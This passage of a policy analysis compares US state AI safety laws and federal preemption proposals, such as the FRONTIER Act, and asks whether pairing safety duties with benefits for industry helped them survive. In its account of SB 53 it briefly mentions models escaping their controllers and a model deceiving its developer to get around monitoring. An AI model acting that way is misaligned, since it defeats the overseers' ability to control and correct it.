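American states allow a rough comparison between safety provisions passed with measures for industry and those passed without them, which the European Union's single AI Act can't provide. California, Texas and Utah each put duties or bans in the same law as measures to help AI companies or researchers, while Colorado and New York passed safety laws without such measures. If bundling protects safety provisions, those in California, Texas and Utah should have held up better.

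### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote two bills that would set duties for frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Both bills also included a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster that researchers and others could use for AI work.

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom argued that the bill applied strict rules to the largest models regardless of how people used them and could hold back innovation. He then convened a group of experts, which reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow its recommendations. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

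| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53 before its last amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developers with revenue above $100 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
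| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | A share of the model's computing cost, starting at 10 percent | $10 million | $1 million |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes | Yes, once funded |

CalCompute was in both bills, so it cannot explain why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other. The duties on companies changed far more. California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for the Assembly's vote, calls SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and lists 13 late amendments, most of which weakened it. The amendments removed the bill's whistleblower protection for contractors and made developers' risk assessments of models they use internally confidential. They also took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology may now only recommend changes to the Legislature.

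Three business groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and thought a $1 million penalty was too much for a paperwork error. They also objected to the revenue threshold, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The governor's experts had warned about this too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The criticism is fair but odd from groups that also wanted lighter rules, since addressing it would have put more companies under the full duties.

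Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that developers might otherwise cut back their safety programmes to compete, and that the law would hold all of them to practices many already followed. This is a competitiveness argument for regulation, and Anthropic had an interest in making it, because the law would require few changes from the company and would bind any rival that did less.

### What SB 53 requires

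California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its controllers.

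For each new model, the developer must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. It has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. It may not punish safety staff who report serious dangers.

Suppose two companies each train a model above the computing threshold, one with $600 million in revenue and the other with $400 million. The larger company has all of these duties. The smaller must report incidents and publish basic facts about its model, such as its intended uses, but does not need a framework or summaries of its risk assessments. The section on civil penalties covers only large developers, so the smaller company would not face the $1 million penalty if it failed to report an incident. For the larger company, one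 maximum penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

The law leaves the content of the framework mostly to the developer. The company can change its commitments if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Since a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has some reason to promise less or to write vaguely. Still, a company that ignores its published commitments now breaks the law, which was not true when those commitments were voluntary.

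### Why the duties started and CalCompute did not

SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium to design CalCompute, preferably within the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027 on its cost, management and users. That section becomes "operative only upon an appropriation in a budget act" or another funding measure, and SB 53 itself appropriated nothing. The sections on developers have no such condition and took effect in January 2026, regardless of whether the state had hired staff to enforce them.

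The Government Operations Agency, which would house the consortium, estimated that the planning work would cost $2.5 million. California had passed its main 2025 budget three months before Newsom signed the law, so the 2026 budget was the first regular opportunity to fund the work.

The Legislature apparently provided no money for CalCompute. California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 23 April lists no CalCompute item among the agency's requests, and neither does the committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May, when the subcommittee voted on its remaining items. The committee's analysis of the June budget bill, *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), does not mention the project under general government or the University of California. The UC CalCompute Coalition had been nominating candidates for the consortium, but nobody can appoint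 the consortium's members until the Legislature provides the money.

California could easily have afforded the planning work. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* (2026) reports that the state expected $18 billion more revenue over three years than it had forecast in January, and attributes the state's strong revenue to the AI industry. The consortium would have cost less than 0.02 percent of that increase. The state also budgeted $400,000 a year to attract emerging industries, including AI, according to California State Budget's *General Government and Statewide Issues* (2026). But a full cluster would have cost far more, and legislators who expected deficits in later years may not have wanted to start a project they could not finish.

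The clause also means that California's agency has no legal duty to produce the CalCompute report until the money arrives. NSF, by contrast, broke the law when it failed to revise its instructions for applicants. If the Legislature funded the consortium in its next regular budget, in the summer of 2027, the report's due date would already have passed.

KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the state's community colleges are asking for $21 million next year to develop their own AI network. The University of California is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. There is therefore demand for public computing, but the colleges and universities may not meet it through CalCompute.

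New York, by contrast, created its public computing project separately from its AI safety law. The project, Empire AI, is run by a consortium of universities and has its own funding and institutional backers. A CalMatters (2025) commentary on CalCompute put Empire AI's size at $400 million. New York's example weakens the idea that a public computing project must be attached to a safety bill to pass, though Empire AI may have had a more determined governor behind it.

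### Enforcing SB 53

The governor asked for money to implement the duties on developers. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists $618,000 and two positions for the Office of Emergency Services, and $2.2 million and eight positions for the attorney general's Department of Justice. The Department of Technology sought one manager and $360,000 for temporary help. The requests total 11 positions and about $3.2 million in the first year, not counting the manager's salary.

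In March, committee staff recommended approving the Department of Technology's request and left the other two open. The department had warned that without new staff it would miss its January 2027 deadline for advising the Legislature on SB 53's definitions. The committee's summary of the final budget, also called *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), gives examples of recent laws funded under general government. SB 53 is not among them, but the list is not complete, so the departments may well have received what they asked for.

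In December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a framework written to comply with it. The first public dispute came in February 2026, when Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said that OpenAI's own framework required safeguards against misbehavior by such a model, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

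The dispute illustrates the problem with letting companies write the rules they must follow, because a company can also claim to know best what an unclear rule means. But the Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had published a framework, and SB 53 gave the accusation possible legal consequences. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a watchdog that finds a violation has to persuade the attorney general to act.

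Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether companies comply with the confidential duties. The law exempts incident reports, whistleblowers' reports and assessments of internal use from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general will publish anonymized summaries but do not have to start until January 2027. Few incidents in those summaries could mean that the models are safe or that companies are not reporting. The definition of an incident also excludes many near misses. For example, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, although a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt.

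### Texas: bans that depend on intent

Texas began with a much broader bill, HB 1709, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, introduced in December 2024. It would have required companies that develop or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and companies that use them to assess the systems' effects. The bill also included a regulatory sandbox.

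Business groups objected to the cost, and in March 2025 Capriglione replaced the bill with HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It kept the sandbox but dropped most of the duties on private companies. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

HB 149 mainly bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide, violence or crime, to discriminate unlawfully, or to produce child sexual abuse material. It also bans government agencies from using AI for social scoring and requires them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system.

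HB 1709 would have required an employer to check whether its hiring software rejects far more women than men. Under HB 149, an employer whose software does this breaks the AI law only if it meant to discriminate, and unequal results are not enough to prove intent. Ordinary employment law still applies, but an employer that never tests its software faces little legal risk under HB 149, and a rejected applicant would have trouble discovering the pattern alone.

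Texas's sandbox lets an approved company test an AI system for up to 36 months without some of the licences or permissions it would otherwise need. The Department of Information Resources runs the sandbox and cannot waive the law's bans for participants. This is a sensible way to combine a benefit to industry with safety protections, because the protections stay in force during testing. Keeping the bans also burdens industry little, since few companies would want to test a product designed to encourage suicide.

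Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, and must first give a company 60 days to correct a violation. The penalty for a violation that the company cannot correct can reach $200,000. HB 149 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to judge the bans or the sandbox. Even full compliance would show little about the law's effect, because it forbids few things that companies were likely to do.

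### Utah: a sandbox that companies used

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149) took effect in May 2024. It required businesses to disclose that a customer was dealing with generative AI if the customer asked. People in regulated occupations, such as doctors and accountants, had to disclose it without being asked. A business could not escape consumer protection law by blaming its AI for a misleading statement. Fines could reach $2,500 per violation.

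The industrial half of Utah's law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy inside the state's commerce department. The office can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax particular rules or reduce penalties while a company tests a product. It also studies AI's risks and advises legislators on new rules, and that advice can draw on what it learns from the tests.

Legislators narrowed the disclosure duty in 2025. Businesses now have to tell customers they are using AI only if a customer clearly asks, and regulated professionals must volunteer the information only in high-risk interactions, such as those involving medical advice or sensitive personal data. A business is also protected from penalties if its AI identifies itself as AI throughout the conversation. This protection probably does customers no harm, since they still learn that they are dealing with AI. The exemption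 for lower-risk interactions removes some information, though perhaps not the information people most need.

In the same session, Utah extended the act's expiry date from May 2025 to July 2027. It also passed a separate law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, which drew on the work of the office created to help companies experiment. The law's new safety rules require companies to disclose that these chatbots are not human, and bar companies from selling users' health information or targeting advertising based on what users tell the chatbot.

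Utah made an early mitigation agreement with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health app for young people. In January 2026 the state announced another with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for certain common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can act alone, so the agreement replaces the safety rule requiring a doctor's approval with a narrower one. Whether patients end up safer depends on how well the state monitors the results.

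Utah's law therefore has the most active industrial provisions of the three bundled laws. Its safety provisions are modest, but the office gave legislators a place to send difficult questions and get practical advice. This may be a benefit of bundling that is unrelated to winning votes.

### Colorado: duties that never began

In May 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law on high-risk AI. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, insurance or medical care. The law required developers and the organizations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Organizations using the systems also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, tell people about its use and let them appeal unfavorable decisions. These duties were to begin on 1 February 2026.

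Governor Jared Polis published his doubts about the law when he signed it. He worried that it would burden an industry important to the state and urged legislators to improve it before it took effect. Opponents therefore had nearly two years to seek changes, with the governor's encouragement. A bill to amend the law failed in May 2025 because the two sides could not agree. Legislators tried again in August, in a special session called mainly because of a budget shortfall, but agreed only to delay the law until 30 June 2026.

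Colorado's legislators replaced the state's AI law during the 2026 session, before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, drops the general duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. It keeps duties to tell people when an automated system plays an important part in a decision about them, to explain unfavourable decisions, and to offer people a way to correct wrong data and have a person review the decision. These duties start on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the old law was originally due to take effect.

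An applicant rejected by hiring software will still have some rights in Colorado, more than under the Texas law. But the employer no longer has to check for bias in advance. That matters because an applicant can contest their own rejection but can't tell from it whether the software treats a group unfairly, which requires comparing thousands of decisions.

Colorado delayed its law and then weakened it. The delay probably helped opponents, because few companies had yet invested in complying. But the original duties also applied to thousands of employers, banks, hospitals and schools, many of which had no experience assessing software. Some of their objections would have remained even if the legislature had kept the original start date.

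### New York: the governor's amendments

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill did not give the industry a computing cluster or regulatory sandbox in return.

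Technology companies and investors argued that the bill would damage New York's AI industry and add to a patchwork of state rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. New York governors can obtain such changes because the legislature passes most bills months before sending them to the governor, and sponsors usually prefer an amended law to a veto.

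The amendments, passed in early 2026, brought the act close to California's SB 53. They removed the ban on risky releases, limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul presented the result as a common standard for the country's two leading technology states. California's earlier concessions helped weaken New York's law, because companies could ask why New York needed stricter rules.

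Some parts of the New York act remained stronger than California's law. Developers must still report an incident within 72 hours, and the act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The office can charge large developers for its costs, so it depends less on the state budget than California's enforcers do. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for developers.

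California dropped its audit requirement, but Illinois has since adopted one. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

### Whether bundling made a difference

| Provision | In force | Money | Carried out | Original substance |
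|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, duties on developers | Yes, since January 2026 | Governor proposed 11 positions | Partly; the state's first summaries are due from January 2027 | Audits dropped and penalties cut before passage |
| California, CalCompute | No, awaits an appropriation | Apparently none | No | Kept on paper |
| Texas, bans | Yes, since January 2026 | Ordinary budget of the attorney general | Too early to judge | Most duties on companies dropped before passage |
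| Utah, disclosure | Yes, since May 2024 | Ordinary state budget | Office running and advising legislators | Narrowed in 2025 |
| Colorado, high-risk duties | No; replacement starts January 2027 | Ordinary budget of the attorney general | Never | Largely lost; notice and appeal kept |
| New York, duties on developers | No, start in January 2027 | Office can charge large developers | Registration open | Ban on risky releases dropped and fines cut |

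The table gives only weak support for bundling. The safety provisions of all three bundled laws are in force, and those of Colorado and New York are not. But New York's start date was part of a deal and is less than a month away, so its difference from the bundled laws will soon disappear. The Texas provisions are in force partly because legislators had already removed the ones that companies most disliked.

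Comparing states that tried to impose similar duties is more informative. California and New York both tried to regulate frontier developers, but only California's bill included a computing cluster. Both states gave up audits or a ban on risky releases and ended up with nearly the same law. Texas and Colorado both tried to make companies prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Texas dropped those duties before passing its bill, which included a sandbox. Colorado passed them in a bill without a sandbox and removed them later. Including industrial provisions did not save the strictest duties in either pair.

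The kind of duty seems to have mattered more than the bundling. Laws on frontier developers affect a few rich companies, several of which already published safety frameworks, while laws on high-risk systems affect organizations throughout the economy, most of which would have had to start from nothing. In each pair, the states ended up with similar duties even though their bundles differed.

Even this is weak evidence, because the states differ in other ways. Texas has a Republican government and Colorado a Democratic one, and New York's governor could copy a compromise that California had already reached. The states also influenced one another, so their outcomes are not independent. With only five laws, the two unbundled ones, Colorado's and New York's, would do worst by chance one time in ten even if bundling had no effect.

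With so few cases, a small benefit from bundling could be easy to miss. CalCompute may have won SB 53 a few votes from legislators who cared about universities, and Utah's office may have made businesses more willing to accept disclosure rules. The five states are better evidence against the stronger claim that adding something for industry is enough to protect a demanding safety duty. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though it included CalCompute, and Texas abandoned HB 1709's main duties despite its sandbox. All of these laws also face federal attempts to override them, which could undo duties whether or not they were bundled.

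## Federal bills that trade safety rules for overriding state law

In most of the earlier cases, industry gained money, computing resources or lighter rules. Since 2025, members of Congress have worked towards a different bargain, in which AI companies would get a single set of national rules and accept some federal safety duties in exchange. None of these proposals has become law, so only their wording can be judged, not their funding or enforcement. The wording still matters, because several earlier provisions failed over how they were written.

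### The 2025 pause on state laws

The first attempt to override state AI laws offered almost no safety rules in return. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. A budget bill was attractive because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules keep out measures that have little to do with the budget, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have broken those rules.

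Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. His version added $500 million to BEAD, a $42.45 billion programme that helps states extend broadband. A state that took any of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. The new money averaged $10 million a state, which California could easily have refused. But critics, including Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording could also put existing BEAD funding at risk, including about $1.9 billion for California.

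In late June Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to cut the pause to five years and to exempt more state laws, including those on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. A law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. A company could therefore have argued that a state law requiring chatbots to check users' ages was too burdensome to be exempt.

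Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed. Still, supporters of preemption had learned they would need to offer more than broadband money.

### The December 2025 executive order

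Republican leaders next tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so this one relies on indirect pressure:

- The Attorney General sets up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
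- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws.
- As far as federal law allows, states with such laws lose access to BEAD money left over after network construction, which amounts to roughly $20 billion nationwide. Other agencies consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and White House advisers draft a law to override state rules.

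Under the order, the law that the advisers were to draft would not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the state's own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to that law, so the order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

The lawsuits may be the weaker threat. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. That ruling makes the commerce argument harder to win. States including New York and Illinois kept legislating after the order. Colorado did replace its AI law, the only one the order criticised by name, but its governor had wanted changes since 2024.

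### The 2026 proposals

In June 2026 the White House was negotiating over a package that Blackburn was drafting. Stan (2026) reports in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that the package would have blocked state AI regulation for three years in exchange for Congress passing the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act and an age-verification requirement. Free-speech groups objected. States would have lost rules on AI development, while the new federal duties would have dealt mainly with children's internet use and imitations of real people.

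Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan matched federal safety rules more closely to the state laws they would override. Their draft of the Great American AI Act, released on 4 June, would have replaced state laws on the development of AI models with federal duties on the same developers. The 269-page draft absorbed several existing bipartisan bills, as the law firm DLA Piper notes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Much of it would have helped industry and researchers directly, through shared computing, scholarships and prize competitions.

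On 23 July they and four colleagues introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *FRONTIER Act* leaves out the research and workforce programmes, so industry's main gain from it is a uniform national rule.

Meanwhile, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the Republican majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were negotiating their own bill. They had not published a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what Reuters learned from people close to the talks. The terms of the June draft below come from its opening sections and from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

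| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Senate draft, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations and revenue above $50 million; heavier duties above $500 million | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties depend on revenue and AI spending | Those with the most advanced models |
| Duties | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, audits by licensed verifiers, whistleblower protection | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks |
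| Enforcer | The federal testing centre licenses verifiers; federal and state attorneys general can sue | A new Under Secretary of Commerce; the US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in can sue | The federal government could block a release, and the company could challenge it in court |
| Money | $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029, plus fees | None authorized; fees cover registration only | No published figure |
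| State laws overridden | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | State AI laws, with no published limits |
| Expiry of the override | Three years after enactment | None | No published date |

In both House texts, fines for breaking the main duties could reach $1 million per violation for each day that the violation continues.

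The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend a model without going to court first, and the order would bind the developer at once. A provisional order could last 45 days, and in most cases no court could review it during that time. Congress could instead require a judge's approval first, but the model would stay available until the judge ruled. Even a few days' delay could matter if the model were helping someone build a biological weapon. But a hearing beforehand would protect the company much better against an order that was mistaken or politically motivated.

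The FRONTIER Act would also limit the government by making the bill's emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export controls for that purpose, for example. This is a second benefit to industry in the safety half of the bill, because it would protect companies from the kind of informal licensing that critics saw in the administration's actions of June 2026.

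### What the FRONTIER Act would override

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the override targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The bill does not override general laws that don't single out AI developers, rules for organizations that use AI, laws protecting minors, or states' purchasing rules.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption is narrower than the June draft's. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. That law has little to do with catastrophic risk, so it would probably remain in force under the FRONTIER Act. The June draft also depended on a distinction between developing a model and deploying it, which the Future of Privacy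 Forum expected to cause disputes. For example, a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public might still force a company to retrain its model.

The July wording bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that the duties in SB 53 are not new because they have applied since January 2026. The sponsors clearly intend the bar to cover those duties, but a court might begin with the text.

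The override is also broader than the federal duties in at least one respect. The federal duty to report incidents would apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations, but the override covers incident reports about any AI model. If a company lost control of a smaller model, federal law would not require a report, and a state apparently could not require one either. The Under Secretary could not extend the federal duty to smaller models, because the bill allows the threshold only to be raised.

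State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties, which would preserve some of the states' role. But they would first have to opt in under procedures that the Under Secretary "may" write. If the Under Secretary wrote none, states could lose their own laws and have to go to court over whether they could enforce the federal one.

### When preemption begins before the federal duties

Suppose the FRONTIER Act became law on 1 March 2027. It sets no separate start date for the override, so California, New York and Illinois would lose the covered parts of their laws that day. The federal duties would start in stages:

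| Subject | State rules stop | Federal duty starts |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on new models | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| Reports of safety incidents | 1 March 2027 | When the Commerce Department opens a reporting channel, due by 28 August 2027 |
| Published safety framework | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| Yearly compliance audit | 1 March 2027, before Illinois's audits begin | 1 March 2028 |
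| Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier | No state equivalent | One year after the department licenses the first verifier able to take on the work |

For a year, no law would require a large developer to publish a safety framework or follow the one it had published. Most developers would probably keep their frameworks, since they wrote them before any law required it and would soon need them again. But a company that broke its commitments during that year would face no penalty under either system. For up to six months, developers would also not have to report most incidents, although they would still have to tell the police within 24 hours about any incident that put lives in imminent danger.

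These dates assume that the Commerce Department meets its deadline. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules and open the reporting channels, but the bill sets no consequence for being late. The framework and audit duties would begin after a year regardless. The other two duties depend on the department acting, though the bill would override state law either way. If the department never opened the reporting channels, developers would not have to file most incident reports, and if it never licensed a verifier, the largest companies would never need one.

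The department would also have little money for the work, because the bill authorizes none. The bill creates the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with the June draft, which would have authorized $100 million a year for the existing testing centre and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. It expresses doubt that a new office could find a leader, hire staff and write the rules in 180 days. The Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without waiting for Senate confirmation, which would save some time. The June draft's $100 million was only an authorization, but it was ten times the centre's 2026 ceiling and would have shown appropriators how much the sponsors thought the work required.

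A court could create a more lasting gap by striking down the federal reporting duties and leaving the rest of the law standing, because states would still be unable to impose their own. Companies might argue that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech, as technology firms have argued against other disclosure laws. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), an essay from the Canary Institute, points out that nothing in the bill ties the override to the federal duties, and argues that one sentence could fix this by ending the override if the duties are struck down.

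### When a three-year preemption ends

The June draft limited this danger by ending its override of state law three years after enactment. States could then have regulated model development again, while the federal duties continued. Preemption suspends a state law without repealing it, so SB 53 would probably have become enforceable again without a new vote.

But the three years would have run from enactment, not from the start of the federal duties. Developers would have had until March 2028 to get their first licensed audit, leaving two years of audits before the override ended. If the government had licensed the auditors two years late, roughly as late as the National Science Foundation is with its ethics requirement, states would have regained their powers just as the first audits began. The testing centre's funding authorization would have expired in September 2029, five months before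 the override.

States might also find it hard to resume enforcement. California would have little reason to keep specialists for a law it could not enforce, and New York's new office could hardly keep charging developers for work it was no longer allowed to do. Companies would have organized their compliance around one set of rules and would ask Congress to extend the override.

Congress has temporarily overridden state law before. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from introducing taxes on internet access for three years, and Congress extended the ban repeatedly before making it permanent in 2016. The comparison with safety rules is imperfect because a tax ban is popular with voters and needs no federal agency to replace the state rules. Still, it suggests that an expiry date gives states a chance to bargain again but doesn't guarantee that they will regain their powers.

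### One national standard or a federal minimum

One argument for a single standard is that a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and cannot easily build a separate version for each state. The strictest large state can therefore set the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Another argument is that the federal government has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators lack. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Obernolte's office presents the bill as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

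A federal rule can also be stricter than the state rules it replaces. The FRONTIER Act would require yearly audits of large developers nationwide, while California and New York either dropped audit requirements or never secured them. It would shorten the deadline for most incident reports from California's 15 days to 72 hours. It would also allow emergency orders, which have no close equivalent in any state.

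State laws for frontier developers differ fairly little. Those in California, New York and Illinois are very similar, and a company that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. State rules vary much more on AI in hiring, lending and housing, and the FRONTIER Act would leave most of those rules in place. Developers would mainly gain protection against stricter state laws in the future.

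Critics worry about that prospect. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft takes today's floor and "turns it into a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". Both would rather keep the states free to act, because AI changes quickly and Congress has been slow to regulate technology.

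A federal minimum would override only weaker state rules. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report incidents, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. Full preemption would have given companies in those states an extra 12 days, whereas a federal minimum would have left the shorter deadline in place. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline removes this conflict, but no state could later require reports within 24 hours.

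States have also been a useful testing ground. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which tracks state bills through June 2026, finds that the strictest bills mostly failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The House bills borrow most of their structure from those modest laws, so Congress would have had much less to copy if the 2025 pause had passed.

A federal minimum is politically difficult because companies would take on federal duties and still face stricter state rules. They would gain very little, and some members of Congress would lose their reason to vote for it. Most of the compromises therefore limit the override by subject or by time. LawAI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".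 The FRONTIER Act moved in that direction by limiting the override to fewer subjects and adding emergency orders, but it made the override permanent and dropped the funding and the whistleblower protections.

The case for full preemption is reasonably good where a federal duty is already in force and covers the same companies and subject. It is much weaker for smaller models, which the federal duties would not reach, and for the months before those duties begin.

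### Chip controls and the defence bill

Supporters of preemption and supporters of tighter security have both tried to attach their proposals to the annual defence bill. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the bill for fiscal year 2026. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. This combined a security control with a benefit for American AI companies, which wanted more chips.

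Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, lobbied against the measure, and negotiators left both it and preemption out of the final text in December 2025. The day after they released that text, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. A bill that is almost certain to pass can carry a safety provision into law, but its leaders can also drop any single provision without endangering the rest.

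### Where the proposals stand

None of the 2026 proposals had become law by early December. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee vote that month. After a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted new rules on containing models. On 16 September, Representatives Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Trahan was still revising the proposal in November.

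The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes the criticism that the June draft drew from industry, civil society and labour groups. The Senate talks had similar trouble. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, and in September Cantwell publicly raised concerns about the negotiations. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, still considered the Senate bill the most likely route to a law that year. The negotiators had not agreed on who would test the models, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts.

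Any bill the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so a bill reintroduced in the next Congress would override duties that already bind companies in three states.

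## Which drafting choices protected safety provisions

The table compares how lawmakers and officials wrote the main provisions. Its last column shows, in order, whether each provision is in force, has money, has been carried out, and retains its original substance. "Shared" means the provision relies on an agency's general budget. The fourth test compares the provision with its text as first enacted or signed, so anything negotiators removed earlier does not count.

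| Provision | Kind | Money | Deadline | If late | Enforcer | Four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS limit on expansion in China | Condition on subsidy | In the act | Before each award | No agreement, no subsidy | Commerce Department | Yes / yes / apparently / mostly kept |
| NSF foreign-talent certification | Condition on grants | NSF's yearly budget | August 2024 | Nothing | NSF | Yes / shared / yes / kept |
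| NSF research ethics, Section 10343 | Instruction | None dedicated | August 2024 | Nothing | NSF | Yes / little / main duty ignored / kept on paper |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Instruction | NIST's yearly budget | January 2023 | Nothing | None; voluntary | Yes / shared / yes / kept |
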